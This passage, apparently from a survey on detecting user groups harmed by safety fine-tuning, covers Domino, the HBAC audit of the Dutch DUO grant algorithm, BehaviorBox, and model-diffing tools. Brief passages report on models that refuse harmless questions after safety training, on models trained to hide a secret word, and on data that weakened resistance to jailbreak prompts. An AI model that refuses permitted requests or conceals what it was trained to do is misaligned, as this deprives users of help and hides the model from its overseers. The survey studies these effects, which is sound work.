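Domino needs a correct label for every input, but most requests to a chat model have many acceptable answers. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models, partly because it is much less clear what counts as an incorrect text than an incorrect label. A comparison needs no correct label, but the developer still has to decide which of two answers is better.

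Refusals are the easiest case. The developer could record whether each model answered or refused, then run Domino with the reference model's result as the correct label and the tuned model's result as the prediction. Domino would treat prompts that went from answered to refused as one type of error, and the original formula would work unchanged. This extension is also untested, and it would miss answers that became vaguer without becoming refusals.

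To find those, the developer needs quality scores, which usually come from another language model. That model's scores can be inconsistent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* describes work by Devine (2024) in which GPT-4 ranked the same answers five times. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers and 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones had the same rank every time.

Random errors matter less in a large group. If they give each prompt's change a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average over 100 prompts chosen without looking at the scores has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 points. But the search uses the scores, so with a high γ it can gather prompts where the judge happened to overrate the first answer or underrate the second. Scoring each answer several times and averaging would reduce this.

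Errors that depend on language are harder to remove, because prompts in one language may form a compact region that looks like a real slice. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same questions and answers in several languages and found inconsistent verdicts. Consistency was lowest for languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem. But in *LEXam* (2025), four judges gave law exam answers scores close to the experts' in both English and German, so the difficulty probably depends on the language and the task.

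The judges in *LEXam* also differed in how generously they scored. This affects a before-and-after comparison only if a judge's strictness changes along with the model, as the judge's errors seemed to do in the Korean fine-tuning experiment.

### What the embedding leaves out

In the toy example, the vertical direction separated dose questions from general ones. Suppose instead that the four prompts whose scores fell were written in a dialect that the embedding ignores, so that all ten prompts lie at height 0. With γ = 1, the search would still separate the four, with an objective value of 48, lower than the 68 for pain and sleep, but only because their scores fell. Their horizontal positions, 0, 2, 4 and 6, are mixed in with the others, so the developer couldn't use the embedding to recognize new prompts from the same group. The search would also produce the same cluster if the four scores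 had fallen by chance.

General-purpose embeddings tend to reflect subject matter more than style. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model on texts rewritten in several styles. Of the texts the model ranked as most similar to a given text, 98.8% were other versions of that text. A search based on such an embedding would probably place a question in dialect close to the same question in standard English and far from other questions in that dialect.

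Hua and colleagues saw a related problem when they ran Edisa on embeddings alone. On two of their datasets, this version found links to errors for only 12.5% of the surface and grammatical features they tested, compared with 50% for the full method. They suggest that the embeddings-only version was grouping sentences by meaning.

An embedding can also miss a small difference in content. Adeola changed one fact in each text, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium, and compared the result with a much longer rewrite that kept all the facts. The altered copy scored as more similar to the original in 99.6% of cases. Two questions that differ only in the name of a drug could therefore have nearly identical embeddings, even if the tuned model answers one and refuses the other.

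A developer could repeat the search with an embedding built to capture writing style. *StyleDistance* (2024) trained one on artificial pairs of texts covering 40 features of style, so that texts in a similar style lie close together whatever their subject. This might group people who write in short fragments or in the same dialect, but it would be less useful for finding hospice nurses, whose questions share a subject.

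Another option is to use the tuned model's own activations. Sohoni and colleagues argue that if two groups within a category look identical in the features a classifier uses for its final decision, the classifier must be equally accurate on both. Any group on which it is less accurate must therefore be at least partly separable in those features. Domino got weaker results with the classifier's own activations, so finding the group can still be difficult. The argument also applies to fewer cases in a chat model, where two groups can get the same answers but need different ones. If safety training removes dose information from every answer about morphine, the model's activations may look the same for nurses and for curious readers, even though the nurses lose much more.

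## Auditing a Dutch student-grant algorithm without data on origin

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino mostly on weaknesses they had planted, so they knew which groups it should find. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable search on a deployed system that had disadvantaged a real group. The system was a short set of rules, not a language model, and the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used it to help decide which students to investigate for misusing a grant. The auditors searched for disadvantaged groups without using any data on the students' origin, and they could check the result against official statistics.

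### How DUO scored students

The grant was for students who lived away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO checked whether recipients really lived at the address they gave. It assigned each student a risk score between 0 and 180:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment).

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students in the lowest levels of vocational education. The adjustment covered certain mismatches in a student's recorded age. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. For example, a 19-year-old living seven kilometers from their parents got 65 points for age and distance. With no adjustment, that student would score 52 (medium risk) at university and 78 (high risk) in the lowest vocational levels.

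DUO did not record migration background, according to PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students from non-European migrant families still got the high-risk label at twice the rate of students of Dutch descent. DUO's staff then selected these students for home visits 6.2 times as often as the rest, and 1.8 times as often among students with a low risk score. Some of the unequal treatment therefore came from the staff, and an audit of the scores alone would miss it. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

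Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, had already measured the disparity in the scores using statistics on students' origin. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work there, wanted to know whether a search without those statistics would have identified the same students.

### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

Their method, hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC), comes from work on recommendation systems by Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*. It needs a set of features for each person and a score that is higher when the person is treated worse. In the Dutch audit, the score was 1 for a student labeled high risk and 0 for anyone else. The procedure has five steps:

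1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one whose scores vary most, measured by their standard deviation.
3. Split it in two, so that people with similar features stay together.
4. Keep the split if at least one half has a mean score as high as the original cluster's and both halves reach a minimum size. Otherwise, leave the cluster whole.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

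Because the features were categories, the auditors made the splits with k-modes. It starts from two typical students and assigns everyone else to whichever they resemble more. It then replaces each typical student with the most common value of each feature in that student's group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

Suppose that the search has reached two clusters. The first has 2,000 students, of whom 20% are high risk, and the second has 1,000, of whom 5% are. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of ones. That gives 0.40 for the first cluster and 0.22 for the second, so the method splits the first:

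| | Students | High risk | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 2,000 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Half near their parents | 500 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Half farther away | 1,500 | 150 | 0.10 |

One half has a higher mean than the original cluster. If the minimum cluster size is 400, the method keeps the split, and the students who live near their parents stand out. If the minimum is 600, it rejects the split and reports one cluster with an unremarkable rate of 20%.

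The condition on the mean never rules out a split, because a cluster's mean is a weighted average of the means of its two parts, and one of those must equal or exceed it. The scores don't affect where step 3 divides a cluster either, because k-modes uses only the features. Holstege and colleagues also ran the procedure until no more splits were possible, so the order of the splits didn't matter. In this audit, the risk labels could therefore influence the final clusters only through the choice of minimum size. Domino's mixture model, by contrast, uses the errors to form its clusters.

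### Three clusters of students

The main analysis used data from 2014, the last year in which students at every level of education could receive the grant. Of 248,649 recipients, the auditors left out 34,050 for whom the algorithm had made no prediction, often because the distance to their parents was missing. They searched for clusters in 80% of the remaining 214,599 and kept 20% for testing. They tried four minimum cluster sizes between 5,000 and 30,000 students and kept the one that produced the most clearly separated clusters.

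The search returned three clusters. In the test data, their high-risk rates were:

| Typical students | Number tested | High risk in the cluster | High risk among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often far from their parents | 11,356 | 3.4% | 25.6% |
| Students in higher professional education | 24,650 | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Vocational students, often near their parents | 6,914 | 49.5% | 14.0% |

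All three differences were statistically significant, even the two-point gap for the middle cluster. With nearly 43,000 students, a test can detect differences too small to matter much.

The large gap for vocational students was close to inevitable, because DUO had calculated the scores mainly from education, age and distance, and the auditors formed the clusters from the same three features. Anyone who read DUO's scoring table could have predicted that young vocational students living near their parents would fare worst, but not how many of those students had a non-European background.

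Holstege and colleagues repeated the search on 2019 data, when the recipients were mostly vocational students, and found two clusters. In the test data, 46.3% of one cluster and 17.3% of the other were high risk, a gap of 29 points. The paper gives the difference as 22.19 points, apparently copied from the 2014 results.

### Checking the clusters against national statistics

The auditors never learned any individual student's origin. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had instead given DUO totals for groups of students. The students were grouped by four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands, which make 160 possible combinations. For each combination, the auditors used the share of students with a non-European background, meaning students who were born outside Europe or had at least one parent who was. To protect privacy, the office rounded its counts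 to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten.

Students with the same combination of features always ended up in the same cluster, so the auditors could estimate a cluster's makeup with a weighted average:

non-European share of a cluster = Σ (students in a combination × non-European share of that combination) / students in the cluster.

For example, if a cluster contained 300 students from a combination with a 50% share and 700 from one with a 20% share, the estimate would be (150 + 140)/1,000, or 29%.

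The estimated non-European share was 41% in the vocational cluster, 17% in the middle cluster and 10% in the university cluster. In 2019, it was 36% in the cluster with more high-risk students and 14% in the other. The search used no data on origin, but it ranked the clusters in the same order as these shares.

The clusters match students' origins less closely than that ranking suggests. By these percentages, about 59% of students in the worst-treated cluster had a Dutch or other European background. That cluster held only about 35% of students with a non-European background, and roughly half of them were in the middle cluster. If origin made no difference within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have been rated high risk, compared with 18% of the rest, a ratio of about 1.5. Erasmus Magazine reported a ratio of 2, but it compared them only with students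 of Dutch descent and may have covered other years. The clusters therefore seem to capture only part of the disparity.

Without the national statistics, the auditors would have known only that vocational students living near their parents were often labeled high risk. Someone would still have had to suspect a connection with origin and find a way to check it. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method as a starting point for experts, who must judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

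### Features that stood in for origin

A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected trait and so can disadvantage people with that trait. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a European court case about pensions, where rules that disadvantaged part-time workers in Spain amounted to indirect discrimination against women because women made up more than 80% of those workers.

In DUO's algorithm, the main proxies were vocational education and living near one's parents. Both raised a student's score and were more common among students with a non-European background. Students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background, but the algorithm gave younger students more points, so the age rule on its own probably narrowed the gap. Combined with distance, however, it could widen the gap, which an audit that checked one feature at a time would miss. Students with a non-European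 background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometer of their parents, a group that received some of the highest scores.

European law allows a rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. PrivacyWeb reports that DUO had no such objective justification for its distinctions.

### Using HBAC on a chat model

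A developer could run the same search on the effects of safety fine-tuning by replacing the high-risk label with the change in answer quality. Algorithm Audit has released the method as free software, which takes a table with feature columns and one numeric score per row, according to its manual, *Detecting higher-dimensional forms of proxy bias*. The software treats low scores as harmful, so the developer could give each prompt a row and enter T(x) − R(x), the tuned model's score minus the reference model's. Each cluster's average would then be its D(S). Holstege and colleagues say that HBAC works with any score, but they didn't test this one.

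The features are much harder to supply for a chat model. DUO's algorithm used a few recorded facts, so the auditors knew which columns mattered, but a chat model's response can depend on anything in the conversation. The quality scores are also noisier, because an AI judge may score the same response differently each time, while DUO's formula always gave the same student the same score.

The columns could be the numbers in a text embedding. This is close to the original method, in which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya clustered users by embeddings from the recommendation system and then used a second model to describe each cluster. But HBAC's splits ignore the score, so it would divide the prompts mainly by whatever the embedding represents best, usually topic.

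In the earlier example of ten medical prompts, HBAC would first separate questions about pain from questions about sleep. Each cluster would contain two dose questions and three general ones, and its D(S) of +1 would hide the loss on the dose questions. With a minimum cluster size of two, HBAC would then separate the dose questions within each cluster, and their D(S) would be −2. With a minimum of three, it would stop after the first split and find no loss.

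The other option is to use facts about each conversation, such as its language, its length or the user's country. Algorithm Audit took a similar approach to a program that flags false posts on Twitter. OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) describes the data columns, which included the number of followers, links and hashtags but not the text itself. Columns like these are easy to read, but a group can appear only if it differs in something the developer thought to record. Hospice nurses, for example, probably don't differ from other users in message length or country.

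The outside check would also be difficult, because no statistics office publishes the occupations or first languages of a chat service's users. A developer could survey volunteers and use their answers to estimate the makeup of each cluster, much as the auditors did with national totals. But people who agree to a survey may differ from those who don't.

### Weak points of the method

The minimum cluster size limits which groups the search can find. For the 2014 data, the smallest minimum Holstege and colleagues tried was 5,000 students, about 3% of the data they searched, so a group making up 2% could not have had its own cluster. Lowering the minimum lets smaller groups appear but also produces more clusters that look bad by chance. In simulations where everyone was treated alike, the clusters still seemed to differ on the data used for the search, but the differences disappeared on new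 data. The researchers also corrected for the number of clusters tested.

The result also depends on how the method makes its splits. HBAC never undoes a split, so a group cut in half early on stays divided. In a trial by the City of Amsterdam, k-means, which groups points around averages, found the largest gaps on real data. DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, did better on artificial data with small pockets of errors. This version of HBAC included the errors among the features, so the errors influenced the splits. When the errors were weighted too heavily, the clusters contained people who had little in common except that the algorithm had misjudged them. Domino's γ setting involves the same trade-off.

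Some clusters match no group that people recognize. The Twitter program wrongly flagged true posts 8 percentage points more often in one cluster of 249. Its users tended to have verified accounts and many followers, and to write short posts with few hashtags. Another cluster, where the program more often missed false posts, had only 46 members. PyPI's *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan* reports that the findings held up across 162 combinations of settings, so they were probably not due to one arbitrary choice. But a panel of experts found no direct link to any protected trait and thought the differences could be justified under certain conditions.

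*A bias detection tree approach for detecting disparities* (Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya, 2023) presents a later method, which searches for combinations of recorded attributes on which a recommendation system makes more errors. Its groups are easier to name, because the attributes themselves provide a description, such as "vocational student, under 19, within a kilometer", but this method also depends on having useful columns in the data.

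### When EU law allows the use of sensitive data

The European Union has recently made it easier to look for bias using data on protected traits. The AI Act's original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to companies that develop or use other AI systems and models, including chat model developers. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

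The exception remains narrow. Processing sensitive data must be strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job;
- use strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes, and restrict who has access;
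- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why the processing was necessary.

Nothing in the article requires a developer of a chat model to look for bias in this way.

The first condition gives developers a reason to try methods like HBAC before collecting sensitive data. If a search without such data works, the exception may not apply. If the search finds a suspicious cluster but can't establish who is in it, the developer has a stronger case for using sensitive data to find out. The ban on sharing could hinder outside auditors. The Dutch audit avoided this problem because the statistics office linked the students to their origins itself and released only totals.

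The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the AI Act, and the EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. EU governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. The final text still has to be negotiated.

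These restrictions cover traits such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not occupation. A developer who wants to know whether nurses get worse answers therefore doesn't need the exception to ask users about their jobs, though the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

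## Comparing a model before and after tuning: BehaviorBox

Domino and HBAC search for weak spots in one system at a time, so a developer has to adapt them to find regression slices. Tjuatja and Neubig developed BehaviorBox at Carnegie Mellon University to compare two language models. It looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other. Tjuatja and Neubig ran it on several pairs of models, including two base models, each compared with its chat-tuned version.

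### Perplexity

Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that already exists. The model goes through the text and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to word i, based on the words before it. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

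Tjuatja and Neubig measured perplexity on about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Llama 2 7B scored 9.9 and its chat version 13.9, so chat training lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct word by about 29%. Some loss is unsurprising, because a chat model has learned to write answers instead of continuing any document. But the average doesn't show which text became harder to predict.

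### How BehaviorBox finds features

BehaviorBox describes each word in the text with 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding from Longformer, a network that takes the surrounding text into account, so the same word gets different numbers in a recipe and in a court ruling. The other two are the probabilities that the two models gave the word.

A sparse autoencoder then learns a set of 3,000 features from these numbers. For each word, it sets all but about 50 features to zero and rebuilds the original 770 numbers as closely as possible from the rest. It can do this well only if its features capture patterns that recur across many words. For example, one feature responded to "were" in phrases such as "if you were". A word can have several features at once, whereas HBAC puts each person in exactly one cluster.

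Without scaling, two probabilities among 770 numbers would have little effect on the result, a problem Domino's developers also ran into. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the input's total magnitude. They chose this share after a trial on 8 million words. About 15% of the features never responded to any word at a 50% share, under 5% at 70%, and about 60% at 90%. When the share was very high, features often grouped words that had nothing in common except a similar gap in probability.

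BehaviorBox next discards features on which the two models perform about equally. For each feature, it takes up to 50 of the words that activate the feature most strongly. It keeps the feature if the median difference in probability is more than 0.1, or if the median difference in log probability is more than 1, which means one model gave the words at least 2.7 times the probability that the other did. The second test catches differences on rare words, where a drop from 0.03 to 0.01 is small but still threefold. Tjuatja and Neubig first tried a standard test for a difference in means, but it accepted features on which the supposedly better model often did worse.

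Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads up to 20 of each feature's words in context, decides whether they form a coherent group and writes a label. In a second pass, it checks the label against the examples and keeps, corrects or rejects it. Tjuatja and Neubig then reviewed the labels by hand.

The 50 words come from the same text that trained the autoencoder, and the probabilities help determine which words activate a feature. Selecting words this way therefore creates some of the gap between the models, so the features need the same kind of separate test as Domino's clusters.

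### What changed in Llama 2

Comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version produced 26 coherent features. The chat version did better on 17 of them, even though its perplexity was much worse.

| Kind of text | Better model | Features | Median difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and public-domain notices in digitized documents | Base | 5 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Double commas between entries in parish registers | Base | 3 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
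| Words for location or movement in stories | Base | 1 | 0.23 |
| Tabs, web addresses and HTML punctuation | Chat | 4 | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Common words, phrases and punctuation, mostly in stories | Chat | 13 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The count of 17 gains to 9 losses doesn't show that chat training helped more than it hurt. Some features are near-copies of one another, and the nine losses cover about three kinds of text. The losses were also often larger than the gains. On three of the features for source notices, the base model gave the words about 700 times more probability than the chat version did, while 12 of the chat version's 17 gains were below 0.2.

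The count also doesn't reflect how common each kind of text is. Each feature's label and scores are based on at most 50 words, so those for all 26 features are based on at most 1,300 of the 80 million words. The change in perplexity depends on the whole text, most of which these features may not cover.

### When the average and the groups disagree

Across the pairs that Tjuatja and Neubig tested, the number of features had little to do with the change in perplexity:

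| First model | Second model | Change in perplexity | Features where the first did better | Features where the second did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +4.06 | 9 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B after DPO | +2.96 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | −1.08 | 5 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | −1.05 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B | −0.05 | 29 | 16 |

A large average change can produce few features if the losses are scattered. Suppose one word in ten, chosen at random, becomes 31 times less likely and the rest stay the same. Perplexity then rises by about 41%, as it did for Llama 2. But in a group of 50 words that share some unrelated trait, only about five will have changed, so the median change is zero and the filter discards the group. If the autoencoder groups the affected words together anyway, they will have nothing else in common, and the labeling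 step will probably reject them.

An average can also stay the same while two groups change a lot in opposite directions. If 80,000 of the 80 million words become 100 times less likely and another 80,000 become 100 times more likely, perplexity doesn't change. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar effect when developers revise the instructions they give a model. In one case, 17 answers switched between right and wrong, but the number of correct answers changed by only one.

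Many of the 45 features that separate Llama from OLMo concern the same thing, tabs and spaces, and may partly reflect how each model family splits text into tokens. The counts depend on chance, because training the autoencoder from a different random starting point gave a partly different set of features. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest combining the features from several runs.

### From predicting words to helping users

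Perplexity and BehaviorBox both measure how well a model predicts text that other people wrote, but users care about what the model writes for them. A chat model may therefore predict library notices badly without having become less useful to anyone. The study's text also included many old books and archived records, and was not a sample of what people send to chatbots.

Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether some of the features also appeared in text the models wrote themselves. They had Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B write 500 passages each without a prompt, then counted eight strings, such as tabs and quotation marks. For six of the eight, the model that predicted the string better also used it significantly more often. This test compared two base models from different families and measured how often they used a string, not the quality of their writing.

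Like the earlier tests of Llama 2, the chat comparisons can't isolate the effect of safety training, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. A developer could better isolate the effect by running BehaviorBox on two models that differ only in safety training.

Word-level features are another obstacle, because a feature such as "were" after "if you" doesn't correspond to any group of users. Tjuatja and Neubig note that the method could in principle work on units as long as a document. Although nobody has tested this version, a developer could describe each prompt by its embedding and two quality scores, R(x) for the reference model and T(x) for the tuned one, and look for features where T(x) is lower than R(x).

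It would also need a different filter. In the cybersecurity study, the models refused fewer than half of the requests about system hardening. If a reference model had answered all of those requests and the other answers had stayed the same, the median change would be zero and BehaviorBox would discard the slice, even though D(S), which is a mean, would show the loss.

### Describing how two models' answers differ

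Other tools compare the answers themselves and describe the differences in words. An early one, *VibeCheck* (2024), proposes traits that distinguish two models. It then tests on held-out answers how well those traits predict which model wrote an answer and which answer people preferred.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) applies the idea separately to groups of similar prompts. Both models answer every prompt in a group. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one description of how they differ. A second language model receives the description and a single new answer, with no label showing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description. The method accepts a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting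 for the number of descriptions tested. Each description costs about nine cents to write and test.

The groups of prompts could serve as candidate slices. Pope and colleagues found a suggestive example in a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 50 groups of prompts about people and other named subjects, about ten descriptions passed the test. The modified model more often left blanks, made factual errors or gave vague answers, even when the prompt had nothing to do with Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59, where guessing gets 0.5. No descriptions passed on 135 sets of prompts about personality and values, so a developer who had used only those prompts would have missed the effect.

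Pope and colleagues also tested a model after changing ten facts in its weights, including one about the capital of Albania. Its answers about entertainers often turned into answers about politicians from Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard test that compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

An accepted description helps tell the models apart, but it can combine several differences, some of them wrong, and it doesn't show that either model's answers are worse. A developer would still have to compute D(S) for the group.

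*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to describe how two models' answers differ, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first, a language model notes the differences in each pair of answers, and the method groups similar notes. The second uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that appear more often in one model's answers. The two did about equally well, but the language model gave broader descriptions. For one pair of models, it found that the newer version used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder found more vertical bars and hyphens.

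Both methods detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this difference appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its users were women. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts were relevant to this assumption, and that the model rarely showed it even on those. A developer looking for losses among nurses would likewise need prompts like the ones nurses send.

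### Linking the prompt to the change

A description such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers" doesn't show which users receive them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) offer a way to link changes in answers to the kinds of prompts that receive them. They run each prompt and answer through Llama 3.3 70B and use an autoencoder to record which of about 65,000 features appear anywhere in each text. They then look for pairs of a prompt feature and an answer feature that occur together more often in newer models.

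They applied this to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. One pair linked role-play prompts with answers that treat objects as people. A test on 185 new role-play prompts, judged by a language model, confirmed that the habit had grown, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time. For safety training, a developer could look for prompt features that occur with refusals or vague answers more often after training than before. A pair such as "doses of pain medication" and "advises seeing a doctor" would describe both the slice of prompts and what its users may have lost.

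Jiang and colleagues report that the autoencoder is also two to eight times cheaper than having a language model compare the answers, largely because they can reuse each answer's features in later comparisons. But the autoencoder can report only features that it has learned and that have labels. About 4,000 of the features had no label, possibly because the company that released the autoencoder removed many related to harmful content. Harmless prompts that look dangerous might activate those features.

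### Results on safety behavior

The studies closest to safety training did not measure lost helpfulness. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looks for problems before training begins by finding autoencoder features that distinguish the preferred answers in a dataset from the rejected ones. It found that Dolci, a public preference dataset, weakened a model's resistance to prompts designed to get around its refusals. Developers could use the same approach to check whether their preferred answers are more evasive on some topics and fix the data before any user is affected.

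Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, train models to describe how fine-tuning changed them. They collected 213 fine-tuned models and measured how much more or less each one complied with harmful requests than the model it came from, in 13 categories such as violence and hacking. They then trained a small add-on that lets a fine-tuned model report these changes, and it worked to some extent on models and categories left out of its training. But they measured only compliance with harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing harmless questions about hacking could count as safer without the measurements showing that any users had lost out.

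A developer can also compare the two models' activations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models, so a feature that only the chat version uses may be something chat training added. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports several refusal-related features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responded to different triggers. The developer could collect the harmless prompts that activate each feature and test each set as a candidate slice.

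Minder and colleagues also found that the original training method for crosscoders identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model when most of them existed in the base model too. The method penalizes every feature it uses, which can push a weak but real feature in the base model down to zero. Their alternative limits the number of active features instead, which largely avoids the problem.

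In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare a larger Gemma 2 model before and after further preference training. They reported that safety-related features increased by 32.8% and multilingual features by 43.8%, while features for managing false statements fell by 68.5%. These figures describe the models' internal features, so they are useful for choosing what to test but can't show that answers became less accurate.

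The newest of these tools turns differences in activations directly into text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use two networks, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions trained to hide a secret word, and the description of the difference revealed the word in most cases. The most informative activations came from the fixed text before the user's message. These activations are the same for every prompt, so they can help show what a model was trained to do but not which users' answers got worse.

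## Checking that a discovered group is real

A search for weak spots returns examples on which a model did badly, and a person then has to identify what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that people often get this wrong, even when the examples clearly belong together. Because the search favors failures, a model can fail on nearly every example returned and still do well on the whole group.

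Suppose a test set contains 200 prompts about veterinary drugs. After safety training, the answers to 20 of them score 3 points lower and the answers to the other 180 score 1 point higher. A search for falling scores may return only those 20, and a reader will describe the group as "questions about veterinary drugs". That description fits all 20, but it also covers the other 180, and D(S) for all 200 prompts is (180 − 60)/200 = +0.6.

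Johnson and colleagues used a model that detects objects in photographs to measure how often people draw the wrong conclusion. They ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Unlike Domino's developers, they planted no weaknesses in the model. Each method produced 20 slices, and the researchers made another 20 by randomly choosing photos in which the model had missed the object.

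Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 photos and described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers collected up to 40 photos that fit each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 points below its accuracy on photos of that object in general. They found enough photos to judge 136 of the hypotheses.

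| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fit most of the photos were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. For Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 60% of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices, and they gave three different ones for 30%.

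The exact percentages depend on how the researchers collected the photos. They used CLIP to rank photos by similarity to the description, then picked the matches by hand. CLIP often ranks clear, typical pictures highest. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 broccoli photos but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. In two other versions of the check, 37% and 68% of the hypotheses were correct, although Domino did best in every version. The photos also came from the same collection as the slices, and the paper doesn't mention leaving out the ones the students had seen. Any overlap would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

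### Collecting every matching prompt

One remedy is to gather all the prompts that fit a description, including those with good answers, and compute D(S) for the whole set. SemSlicer, a tool from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, uses language models to gather them. The user supplies a phrase such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question about each text. In the most accurate automatic setup, GPT-4 answered the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller, cheaper model used those answers as examples to label the whole dataset.

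Keyword search takes fewer resources but misses too many relevant texts. In a set of short texts about hotels, only 6% of those about location contained the word "location". Adding phrases such as "far from" and "close to" to the search raised the share found to 65%.

SemSlicer's developers tested it on 26 groups whose members they already knew. They measured F1, a score that is high only if the tool finds most of the group and includes few outsiders. It averaged 72% for the best automatic setup and 76% when a person helped write the instructions. Rare groups were harder. In a collection of online comments, F1 was 30% for comments about men, which made up 2.5% of the data. But some of the tool's apparent errors were probably mistakes in the human labels. The researchers read 40 comments that the tool seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 belonged in the group.

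Even imperfect labels were useful for finding weak spots. A classifier did significantly worse on seven of the 26 groups than on its dataset as a whole, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all seven. They also produced one false alarm, about texts that mention gay people. The classifier was right on 70.6% of the complete group, slightly above its overall accuracy of 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the texts SemSlicer selected. A labeling model can therefore create a false weak spot by selecting an unrepresentative part of a group, much as a search can.

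Labeling 6,000 texts for one group cost about $1.70 at 2024 prices, compared with an estimated $432 for human labelers. Deciding what to ask for may be harder. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, got many that merely contained words like "she", and then realized that the relevant texts were those about unequal power between men and women. A developer should make such changes using the search data, because changing a description after seeing its result on the confirmation set makes that set part of the search.

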